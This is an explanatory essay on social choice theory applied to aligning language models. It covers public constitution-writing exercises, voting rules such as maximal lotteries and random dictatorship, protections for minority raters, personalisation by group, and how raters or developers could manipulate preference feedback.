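In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. On Polis, 1,002 US adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After moderation, 275 statements remained. Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers kept the statements with the highest group-aware consensus.

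Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the 95 highest-scoring statements. The lowest score among them was 0.723, which means that at least 72.3% of each group agreed with each statement. The researchers did not choose that figure as a standard of acceptability.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post from October 2023, lists some statements that failed, including one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Because the rule selected no statement on this dispute, a model's answers to questions that involve it depend on whatever the rest of its training happens to favour.

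Even if nearly everyone agrees on a principle, such as that a chatbot should be unbiased, they may disagree about which responses follow it. In this project, an AI judged which of two responses better fitted a principle, and the model was trained on those comparisons. The bridging rule therefore selected the principles but did not determine how much each one influenced the model's answers.

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The first showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did equally well in mathematics and language understanding. People who talked with both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Both were research models, and Anthropic kept using its staff-written constitution for Claude. It later added a principle from this research on respect for disability rights, according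 to its 2024 model card for Claude 3.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of these teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, which argues for other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a larger exercise on the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their choices and scored the responses against written criteria. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and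 criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

OpenAI did not use a voting rule to turn these rankings into decisions. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes, which OpenAI adopted, postponed or rejected after an internal review. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with one another to future work. It did not ask participants whether they accepted the final proposals.

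Of the three exercises, this one had the most direct route to deployed models, because OpenAI said it would include the adopted changes in the next version of the Model Spec. The report does not measure whether any model then behaved differently or whether more people found its behaviour acceptable.

### Agents that deliberate for people

A newer approach gives each person an AI representative. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that discuss AI policy on people's behalf. Most of the 746 participants preferred to take part themselves, but they rated the agents above a simpler process in which they gave their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in reported satisfaction between that process and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in fairness.

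The agents shifted policies towards the preferences of the people they represented, but those instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence. Under approval voting or a veto rule, by contrast, writing more does not give anyone a larger vote. The study concerned policy proposals and did not train a model on the results.

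## What do majority-based rules leave to minorities?

Suppose 51 of 100 raters prefer one of two responses and 49 prefer the other. The first response is the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet-consistent rule picks it, and a maximal lottery gives it all the probability, leaving none for the response the 49 prefer. Borda and RLHF without a KL penalty also always pick the first response. Kim and colleagues object that such a policy misrepresents the raters and is prone to the sudden jumps described earlier.

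Losing a vote on a single prompt may not matter much, but the effect over many prompts depends on whether the same people keep losing. If 100 raters split 51–49 on each of 1,000 prompts, and a random 51 are in the majority each time, everyone gets their preferred response about 510 times, but if the same 49 people lose every time, they never get it.

Nash learning mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, so the mixing that Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences doesn't help the 49. Even when the lottery does mix, its probabilities don't follow the number of supporters, because they are set to balance the majority margins against each other rather than to represent people. In the care-home example, 35 raters put B first and 25 put C first, but the lottery gives B 20% and C 30%. In the earlier variant where nine raters move A to the top, B gets 2%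 and C 48%, although 26 raters still put B first and 25 put C first.

### Random dictatorship

The simplest proportional rule, which social choice theorists call *random dictatorship*, is to pick a rater at random and give that rater's favourite response. In the 51–49 case, it gives the majority's favourite 51% of the time and the minority's 49% of the time.

A reward model fitted to a 51–49 split is close to this. Its scores for the two responses differ by only 0.04, which predicts that people will choose the majority's response 51% of the time. Optimising the policy then magnifies the majority's advantage. If the starting model gives both responses equally often, the trained policy gives the majority's response 51% of the time with a KL penalty weight $\tau$ of 1, 60% with a weight of 0.1, and 98% with a weight of 0.01.

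*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves a more general version for raters whose utilities are linear in a response's features. If a model chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the fitted scores predict, each rater is on average exactly as well off as if a randomly chosen rater had decided every question. The proof assumes that users ask the same mix of questions that raters judged.

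With three or more responses, a developer can't implement random dictatorship from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But random dictatorship never picks B in the first case and picks it half the time in the second. The developer would have to ask raters for their favourites, which is hard when the candidates are all possible texts.

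Random dictatorship can also be very wasteful because, as an earlier example showed, it ignores a second choice that nearly everyone likes. Alipour and Goyal prove that its distortion can come close to the number of responses. It also doesn't protect a minority with a lot at stake. If 95 raters mildly enjoy a joke that the other five find deeply hurtful, the joke still appears 95% of the time. *Algorithmic Impact* shows that in such cases the loss of average utility, compared with choosing at random, has no upper limit, although it was limited in the four sets of real preferences the researchers examined.

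### A lottery over authors

Before any human feedback, a language model roughly resembles a random dictatorship among the people who wrote its training text. The model learns to predict how a text continues, so ideally it produces each continuation as often as it occurs in similar texts. If 30% of the relevant texts advise against care homes, about 30% of its continuations should too.

The comparison is loose. Someone who posts online every day has far more weight than someone who never does, and developers change the weights again when they choose and filter the text. The prompt also matters, because a question phrased like a post on a carers' forum tends to produce what people write there. People also don't always write what they would want a chatbot to tell them.

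Later training makes a model's answers less varied, but it can preserve more of their content than that suggests. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that the longer answers of tuned models cover many of the distinct, useful answers that the untuned model would give one at a time. A minority's view can therefore still appear as part of the answer each user gets. This helps when a user wants an explanation, but not when the model must choose a single action.

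### Inferring group sizes from comparisons

Kim and colleagues look for a method that is as proportional as comparisons allow. They group raters by their favourite response. Let $w_i$ be the share of raters who put response $y_i$ first. Their main axiom, *population-proportional alignment*, requires

$$\pi(y_i) \ge \alpha\, w_i \quad \text{for every response } y_i$$

where $\alpha$ is greater than zero and may depend on the raters' rankings. At $\alpha = 1$, every group gets its full share. The method also has to satisfy monotonicity and unanimity, which earlier sections explained, and to limit how much any group can gain by misreporting.

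The comparisons don't reveal $w_i$, but they limit it. Everyone who puts a response first prefers it in every comparison, so its group can't be larger than its lowest win rate, $u_i$. The method treats these upper limits as if they were the group sizes and scales them to add up to 1:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the 51–49 case this gives exactly 51% and 49%. In the care-home example, the lowest win rates are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which again match the true shares. The match isn't always exact. In the variant where the 25 raters who put C first rank B above A, B is the Condorcet winner:

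| Response | Raters who put it first | Lowest win rate | Proportional method | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.40 | 32% | 0% |
| B | 35 | 0.60 | 48% | 100% |
| C | 25 | 0.25 | 20% | 0% |

The method overestimates B's group because the 25 prefer B to A. Every group still gets at least 80% of its share.

No Condorcet-consistent rule can satisfy the main axiom, because it would give all the probability to a Condorcet winner and none to anyone else's favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards responses with a high $u_i$. At its extreme, the method always picks the response with the highest $u_i$, which is the minimax rule from earlier.

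The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ responses, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share. Near-copies of a response also inflate its total probability. If the model in the original care-home example writes C in two wordings that raters like equally, both get a $u_i$ of 0.25, and C's total probability rises from 25% to 40%. With ten such wordings, it would be 77%. A developer would have to group paraphrases before using the method.

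Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the films chosen by RLHF and Nash learning to a random film about 78% and 77% of the time, respectively, but both methods left at least one film's fans with nothing. People preferred the proportional method's choices only 60% of the time, but it gave every film at least 49% of its fans' share.

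They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions about ten colours with 1,000 simulated raters. The worst-served group got 9% of its share, compared with none under DPO, but the model's win rate against the starting model was 62% instead of 86%. The results were less clear on ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating the raters. When the groups wanted different levels of expertise, the worst-served group got 14% of its share, compared with 13% under DPO. When they wanted different styles, it got 50%, compared with 38%. These figures are noisy because GPT-4.1 also sorted the model's responses by the group they suited.

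### Protecting the worst-off group

Proportionality gives a small group little. *Max-min training*, which researchers proposed for language models in 2024, instead tries to make the worst-off group as satisfied as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_k U_k(\pi)$$

where $U_k(\pi)$ is the average utility of group $k$. Gölz and colleagues cite one of the papers behind this approach, by Chakraborty and colleagues, for the argument that RLHF may follow a majority group and ignore a minority.

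The examples so far show how differently the standards treat small groups. For max-min training, the table assumes that all groups value their first, second and third choices equally:

| Method | 51–49 split | 99–1 split | Care-home example (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100–0 | 100–0 | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| Random dictatorship | 51–49 | 99–1 | 40%, 35%, 25% |
| Max-min training | 50–50 | 50–50 | a third each |

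Max-min training gives one rater in a hundred half the responses. This may be right if that rater's needs are urgent, but it seems excessive for a preference about tone. The definition of groups also becomes very important, because anyone who persuades the developer to count them as a separate group gains a great deal.

A version from the same year, by Ramesh and colleagues, gives the model each user's group as an input and trains it to reduce the largest DPO loss in any group by giving more weight to groups with larger losses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that this controls only the largest loss. If one group's members disagree so much that its loss is high whatever the model does, another group's loss can be far higher than necessary without affecting the maximum.

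*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proposes a compromise between majority and minority interests, which is to maximise average utility while keeping everyone above a minimum. Mathematically, this amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The researchers tested it on estimated preferences for 2,387 raters from Community Alignment, the multilingual dataset mentioned earlier. Maximising average utility alone left some raters worse off than if the model had chosen at random, as did RLHF and random dictatorship. Adding the minimum removed the worst harms but reduced average utility, and the loss grew as the researchers raised the minimum. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

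Max-min training requires knowing which group each rater belongs to. Gölz and colleagues note that raters cannot be sorted into groups afterwards if each gives only one anonymous comparison.

### Many reward models instead of one

In 2025, Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira proposed a method that requires neither groups nor the raters' identities. Brodkey and colleagues describe it as training a collection of reward models so that their disagreements match the raters'. If 65% of raters prefer one response to another, about 65% of the reward models should score the preferred response higher.

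In the care-home example, 20 reward models would be enough to match all three results, which no single reward model can do. Eight would rank the responses A, B, C, seven would rank them B, C, A, and five would rank them C, A, B. Then 13 of the 20 would rank A above B, 15 would rank B above C, and 12 would rank C above A. A developer could then train one policy for each reward model and pick among them at random, or show users several responses.

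Matching every split still doesn't guarantee that the reward models represent real people. In the example where every comparison splits 50–50, half the models could rank the responses A, B, C and half C, B, A, even if the raters' actual rankings were B, A, C and C, A, B. The models would then match every split, but none would have the same ranking as any rater.

### Groupwise learning

All of these methods except the one by Ramesh and colleagues give everyone the same distribution of responses. But many chatbots have information about their users from settings, custom instructions or earlier conversations. Brodkey and colleagues use such information to give different users different responses.

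In the simplest example, half the users value only one response and half value only the other. Any single lottery over the two responses, applied to everyone, gives an average utility of 0.5. A policy that uses each user's type can give everyone the response they value, which raises the average to 1. The same approach would satisfy all 100 raters in the 51–49 case.

With separate groups, a developer could simply run Nash learning on each. Real groups overlap, however, because a user may be over 65, a woman and a coffee expert at once. Training a policy for every combination would split the data into tiny pieces, since 20 yes-or-no characteristics have more than a million combinations. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by keeping one lottery for each group and combining them. Each rater gives one comparison, in these steps:

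1. The algorithm looks up the rater's groups and mixes those groups' lotteries, using a weight for each group.
2. It draws one response from this mix and picks a different one at random. The rater says which is better.
3. Each of the rater's groups shifts its lottery towards responses that the comparison favours.
4. A group gains weight in future mixes if its lottery favoured the winner more strongly than the mix did.

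The final policy averages the policies from all rounds. If a group's own lottery would serve its members better than the mix they receive, that lottery keeps gaining weight until the mix serves them equally well.

The guarantee resembles that of a maximal lottery, but it holds within every group at once. With high probability, no fixed lottery beats the learned policy among the members of group $k$ by an average margin of more than

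$$8\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)H}{n_k}} + \frac{8(m-1)H}{n_k}$$

where $m$ is the number of responses and $n_k$ the expected number of raters from the group. $H$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups is cheap, but small groups still need enough raters.

As the number of raters grows, each group gets the same guarantee on average utility that Nash learning gives the whole population. At a choice sharpness of 5, the guarantee is at least 39% of the average utility that the best single lottery for that group would achieve. Ordinary Nash learning doesn't provide this guarantee for each group, since it leaves the group of 49 with nothing. The guarantee improves if a group's members want similar things, and it approaches 100% if they share a favourite that the KL limit allows. If group membership doesn't predict preferences, knowing it doesn't improve the worst case.

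### The coffee experiment

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They defined six overlapping groups: everyone, and five based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They gave the algorithms one simulated comparison per person and measured satisfaction using the ratings of people left out of training. A KL limit kept every lottery fairly close to equal chances. They ran a second test on six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing 16 kinds of reader.

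For each method, they recorded the distortion in the worst-served group:

| Method | Coffee | "Why is the sky blue?" |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chances for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group gets about 78% of the satisfaction that its own best lottery would give. At 1.08, it gets about 93%. The second row shows that the improvement comes from using the groups rather than from other differences between the algorithms.

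Handing out coffees at random served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did. Nash learning raised average satisfaction but lowered it in several groups. Groupwise learning's advantage in the coffee test therefore comes mostly from avoiding that harm, and less from giving each group more of what it likes. Choosing answers at random did badly in the second test, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

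The theory explains little of this success. With 95% confidence and the roughly 3,000 people in each training run, the formula's margin is about 0.85 out of a possible 1, even for the group that contains everyone. The main simulations also assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher, and under that assumption the theory gives no guarantee on satisfaction. The results were similar when some choices were random, at 1.09 against 1.27. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, so groups chosen without seeing the data might benefit less.

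Neither test involved training a language model. The algorithm operates on a fixed list of responses to one prompt, and nobody has yet shown that it works for open-ended text.

### One policy or many

Coffee is an ideal case for personalisation because nobody minds what other people drink. Personalisation also suits much of what raters disagree about, such as length, tone and technical detail. Giving short answers to a user who likes them takes nothing from the majority who like long ones.

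Grouping users helps only as far as the members of each group agree. If 70% of older users want formal answers, the other 30% may be no better off than the 49 were, and the model will also have stereotyped them. Smaller groups reduce the problem but need more data and more personal information. Letting users say what they want is often simpler, and the developer doesn't have to guess from their age or gender.

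Personalisation does more harm on questions that people have to settle together. Suppose a brother and sister each ask the same chatbot whether their father, who has dementia, should move into a care home. If it recommends the move to her and advises him against it, because people like them tend to prefer those answers, both may be satisfied but the family is worse off. It is also harder for the public to hold a company to a standard that varies from user to user.

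People may also see fewer opposing arguments. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, each side approved slightly more of responses that argued for it than of balanced ones, so a model that gave each side the responses it approved of most would give both sides one-sided answers. If utility is measured by approval, this would count as an improvement for everyone. A developer who thinks people should see opposing arguments has to require them separately, as a standard for all users that some will dislike.

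### Decisions that affect other people

Some decisions can't be split between users. *Algorithmic Impact* gives the examples of allocating kidneys and distributing donated food. An AI system that gives a kidney to one patient can't also give it to the patient whom other raters preferred. Many chatbot responses also affect third parties. The father in the care-home example has more at stake than the person asking, as do the victims when someone asks for help committing fraud.

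Proportional rules are a poor choice when a minority wants something harmful. If 1% of raters think that a chatbot should help with fraud, random dictatorship would make it help 1% of the time. Anyone could ask repeatedly, and after 300 attempts they would have a 95% chance of getting help at least once. A majority rule would make the chatbot refuse every time, and most people would want the minority to get nothing in this case.

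When the people who would be harmed are a minority, majority rule does not protect them, and ensuring a minimum level of welfare for everyone affected seems more suitable. But those people may not be among the raters. A patient waiting for a kidney or the father with dementia is unlikely to be judging responses, so a developer would have to represent their interests in some other way.

The amount of conflict depends on the decision. In the data that *Algorithmic Impact* analysed, people's views on kidneys and food mostly differed in strength, while their views on chatbot responses and on whom a runaway car should hit were often opposed. A majority rule therefore has few losers in the first two cases and many in the others.

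## Can raters gain by misreporting their preferences?

A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a better result by reporting a false ranking, whatever the other raters report. Majority vote between two responses is strategyproof, because a rater who votes for the response they like less can only help it win. With three or more responses, raters can sometimes get a better result by reporting a false ranking under Borda, all Condorcet-consistent rules and maximal lotteries.

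### Two impossibility theorems

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that choose one winner from everyone's rankings without using chance. If raters may have any ranking and at least three responses can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the same rater's favourite. Borda, Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny are not dictatorships, so under each of them a rater can gain by misreporting for some sets of rankings.

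In 1977, Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that choose partly at random. Such a rule is strategyproof if lying never raises a rater's expected utility, for any utilities that fit the rater's true ranking. *Relaxed notions of Condorcet-consistency and efficiency for strategyproof social decision schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2024) restates one of Gibbard's results as a simple test. If a rater swaps two neighbouring responses in their ranking, a strategyproof rule can't lower the chance of choosing the response that moves up, and it must keep the chance of choosing each response outside the pair the same.

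Gibbard also showed that every strategyproof rule is a mixture of rules that depend on a single rater and rules that only choose between two fixed responses. If the rule must also give no probability to a response when all raters prefer the same other response to it, the only option left is random dictatorship, where some raters may be more likely than others to be chosen as dictator.

Maximal lotteries therefore can't be strategyproof, and neither can any other Condorcet-consistent rule. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with $m$ responses and at least three raters, a strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability of at most $2/m$, which is 67% with three responses and 2% with a hundred.

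One strategyproof rule picks each response with probability proportional to its Borda score. This is the same as drawing two responses at random and letting a random rater choose between them, so lying can only get that rater the response they like less. In the care-home example, the rule would pick A with probability 35%, B with 37% and C with 28%. But with $m$ responses, even one that every rater puts first is picked with probability only $2/m$, which makes the rule useless for a model that can write thousands of responses.

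### Lying in the care-home example

With honest rankings, the maximal lottery in the care-home example is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. Now suppose that some of the 35 raters with the ranking B, C, A report C, B, A instead:

| Raters who lie | B against C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75–25 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 74–26 | 49.0% | 20.4% | 30.6% |
| 24 | 51–49 | 4% | 38% | 58% |
| 35 | 40–60 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

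If all 35 lie, C beats both other responses by 60 to 40 and gets all the probability. Suppose these raters value B at 1, C at $c$ and A at 0. They get $0.2 + 0.3c$ on average if they are honest and $c$ if they all lie, so they gain by lying if $c$ is more than 2/7 (about 0.29).

They can do better if only 24 of them lie. Both B and C then become more likely, so the group gains no matter how much its members value C. Even a single liar gains a little, because a maximal lottery can make a response more likely when a rater ranks it lower, as an earlier section showed. The lottery also fails Gibbard's test, since swapping B and C in a rater's ranking changes the probability of A.

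Ranked pairs and Schulze's method choose A, which the 35 like least. If 16 of them lie, B's majority over C becomes the narrowest in the cycle, and both rules switch to C. The 35 clearly gain, because they all prefer C to A.

Borda chooses B, so the 35 have no reason to lie. But the 40 raters with the ranking A, B, C can pretend to like B least. Each lie takes a point from B and gives it to C:

| Raters who lie | A | B | C | Winner |
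|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 110 | 85 | B |
| 6 | 105 | 104 | 91 | A |
| 40 | 105 | 70 | 125 | C |

Six raters are enough to make their favourite response win by lying. But if more than 20 lie, the winner is C, the response they like least.

### When there is a Condorcet winner

It is harder to gain by lying when honest rankings produce a Condorcet winner. Suppose the winner is $x$ and a rater would prefer $y$. The rater already supports $y$ against $x$, so no lie can help $y$ beat $x$, which $y$ must do to become the Condorcet winner. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) cites a theorem by Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly that when the number of voters is odd and a Condorcet winner is certain to exist, choosing that winner is the only strategyproof rule that uses no randomness, lets every option win for some rankings, and is not a dictatorship.

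Raters who misreport their preferences may be able to create a cycle. In the earlier variant of the care-home example, B is the Condorcet winner, and 25 raters rank C first, B second and A last. If they report C, A, B instead, they produce the original cycle and its lottery. B is then no longer certain to win, and the chances are 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. If C is worth 1 to these raters and A is worth 0, they gain on average when B is worth less than 0.375.

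The gamble doesn't help raters who compare two lotteries only by which is more likely to give them the better response, as in the earlier result on participation. Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, proves that no such rater can gain by lying alone when there is a Condorcet winner. The proof is for Kreweras's version of the lottery, which ignores the size of the margins, but a short argument covers the usual version too.

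Let $N(y,x)$ be the honest margin of $y$ over the Condorcet winner $x$, counted in votes, so it is at most −1. Let $g(y,x)$ be the rater's honest vote on that pair, +1 for $y$ and −1 for $x$, and let $g'(y,x)$ be the vote they report. The lottery $p$ that results from the lie can't lose to $x$ on the reported votes, so

$$0 \;\le\; \sum_{y \ne x} p(y)\big[N(y,x) - g(y,x) + g'(y,x)\big] \;\le\; -\sum_{y \ne x} p(y)\,g(y,x)$$

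The second step holds because $N$ is at most −1 and $g'$ is at most 1. The last sum is the chance that $p$ gives the rater something better than $x$, minus the chance that it gives something worse. This difference can't be positive, so the rater doesn't gain.

This protection doesn't apply when majority preferences form a cycle, as in the first table, where a single rater gained by lying. It also doesn't apply to groups of raters, since Hoang proves that no Condorcet-consistent rule can stop every group from gaining by lying.

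Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, asks whether ruling out some utility functions can stop raters who maximise expected utility from gaining by misreporting. With four or more responses, Condorcet-consistent rules that meet mild symmetry conditions remain open to manipulation even if each ranking goes with just one possible set of utilities. But with three responses, one such rule is strategyproof if every rater values their second choice exactly halfway between the other two. It picks the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise gives all three responses equal chances.

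### How likely raters are to try

Paid raters have little reason to misreport their preferences. They usually judge a few pairs, don't see other people's answers, and may never use the model. To gain under Borda by ranking B lower than they really place it, a rater would have to know that A and B were close and that few others were doing the same.

Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, lied in screening questions to get access to better-paid tasks, according to studies cited in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026). They gave false answers about, for example, their demographics or the devices they owned. This can put the wrong people in a rater pool, but it isn't evidence that workers try to steer a model.

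Users who rate a deployed chatbot may have more at stake, especially if a company or political campaign organises them. They could choose whichever response favours their product or party, even when they think the other is better, and they wouldn't need to know how others vote. In the Borda example, if raters judge each pair 100 times, six false answers out of 300 would change the winner.

There seems to be no documented case of raters misreporting their preferences to steer a deployed language model. The risk is known mostly from theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists finding less manipulable ways to combine feedback as an open problem.

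*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes weighting and filtering feedback from unvetted users. The method shows each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and estimates the user's reliability from their choices. This should catch careless users. But an organised group could appear reliable by choosing the better model's answer whenever its cause wasn't involved, and an honest user who prefers the weaker model's style would lose influence.

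### Medians instead of means

If raters disagree only about one quantity, taking the median of their requests is a simple strategyproof rule. Suppose five raters want answers of 50, 80, 120, 300 and 400 words. Under averaging, the result is 190 words, and the rater who wants 300 can get exactly that by asking for 850. Under the median rule, the result is 120 words, and this rater can't raise it by asking for more. Asking for less than 120 would only lower it. *Aggregation* presents this as a standard way around the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which doesn't apply here because it assumes that raters may have any ranking.

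Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to models with many features. They use the linear model from earlier sections, in which each rater has their own weights, and assume that the developer wants to maximise average utility. In this setting, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under existing methods for diverse raters, including max-min training.

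In one of their examples, restated here in terms of directness and warmth, the first rater values only directness and the second only warmth. One response has 0.5 directness and 0.5 warmth, and the other has 0.75 directness and no warmth. If both raters report honestly, the developer chooses the first response, which has an average utility of 0.5 against 0.375 for the second. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like directness, the first response's apparent average falls to 0.25, so the developer chooses the second. The first rater's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls to zero.

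In the worst case, a single rater can bring average utility close to zero by falsely claiming an intense preference about a feature that nobody cares about. This example requires everyone else's preferences to be so weak that one rater's strongest possible claim outweighs them all.

Making a method strategyproof can also lower raters' average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorems to prove that, with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in some cases, or 1% with 100 raters. For rules that use chance, the bad case is the one described earlier, where raters have many different favourites but a popular second choice.

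To avoid this result, they assume that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Their method then has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

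If the developer knew everyone's weights exactly, this would be strategyproof. It would also amount to a majority vote on each feature, because the best policy pushes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if negative. A rater who wants more warmth can't gain by exaggerating, since their positive weight already counts as a vote for more.

With real data, estimation errors leave some room for lying. If there are $d$ features and each rater answers $n$ comparisons, the possible gain from a lie shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the comparisons cover the features well. The shortfall in average utility is at most about

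$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

apart from constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term makes the method expensive. With ten times as many raters, each rater has to answer a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that term from growing. An embedding may have thousands of features, while a paid rater may answer only a few dozen comparisons.

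The formula also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as more raters join, which holds for symmetrical preferences but not for lopsided ones. Suppose 60% of raters give warmth a weight of 0.1 and the other 40% give it −1. The median is 0.1 but the average is −0.34, however many raters there are. The method would make the model as warm as possible, although minimizing warmth would give higher average utility. The median resists exaggeration because, like majority rule, it ignores how strong each preference is, and it fails in this example for the same reason.

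### Other ways to encourage honesty

Hao and Duan give more weight to workers whose past answers turned out to be right. In their main example, drivers tell a navigation service which of two descriptions of the traffic is correct, and road sensors later show which one was. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is the best strategy under this weighting. They also prove that the total loss compared with always trusting the most accurate worker grows only like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero. With a median, the average loss doesn't go to zero, because the median never gives the best worker full weight. They report that their method also outperformed existing ones in experiments on fine-tuning language models. But the method needs a correct answer to check against, and no measurement can provide one for questions such as whether a chatbot should recommend a care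 home.

Other researchers have designed payments that make honesty worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

Ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in the previous section's idealised case, where the model chooses with the probabilities that the fitted scores predict and so works like random dictatorship. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows this for raters who never choose at random. Each vote then raises the voter's expected utility by a fixed amount if it is honest and lowers it by the same amount if it is false, so lying never helps. Optimising the policy against the scores afterwards removes this protection, because it magnifies small differences in votes.

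### Bad data and the choice of raters

Careless answers and strategic ones need different remedies. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) found a substantial number of apparently wrong labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and removing them improved the models trained on it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into preference datasets to show whether an answer reflects a real preference. But a strategic rater could pass a consistency check by telling the same lie every time. A filter that removes unusual answers might catch that rater, but it could also remove honest minority views.

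A developer can also change the result by choosing which raters judge which questions, even if every rater is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, give an example with two raters, Alice and Bob. Alice is more likely than Bob to call health advice unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call political answers unsafe. Giving Alice the health questions and Bob the political ones produces more "unsafe" labels than the reverse, although both do the same amount of work.

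The researchers tested this by selecting from existing judgments of chatbot safety. In each of two tests, 104 people judged three responses each, and three people judged each response, with fixed numbers of men and women. They used people's past judgments to assign each response to the people most likely to call it unsafe, then trained a small language model on the judgments those people had actually given. In one test, the share of new responses that the model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% under neutral assignments to 72%. In the other, it rose only from 0% to 5%, so the effect depends heavily on the data.

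In a similar test with ratings of road hazards in videos, the researchers could move the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100. Fixing some of the assignments in advance, using a rule that ignored past judgments, reduced the gap between the two models. A strategyproof voting rule would not have prevented the manipulation, because all the votes were honest.
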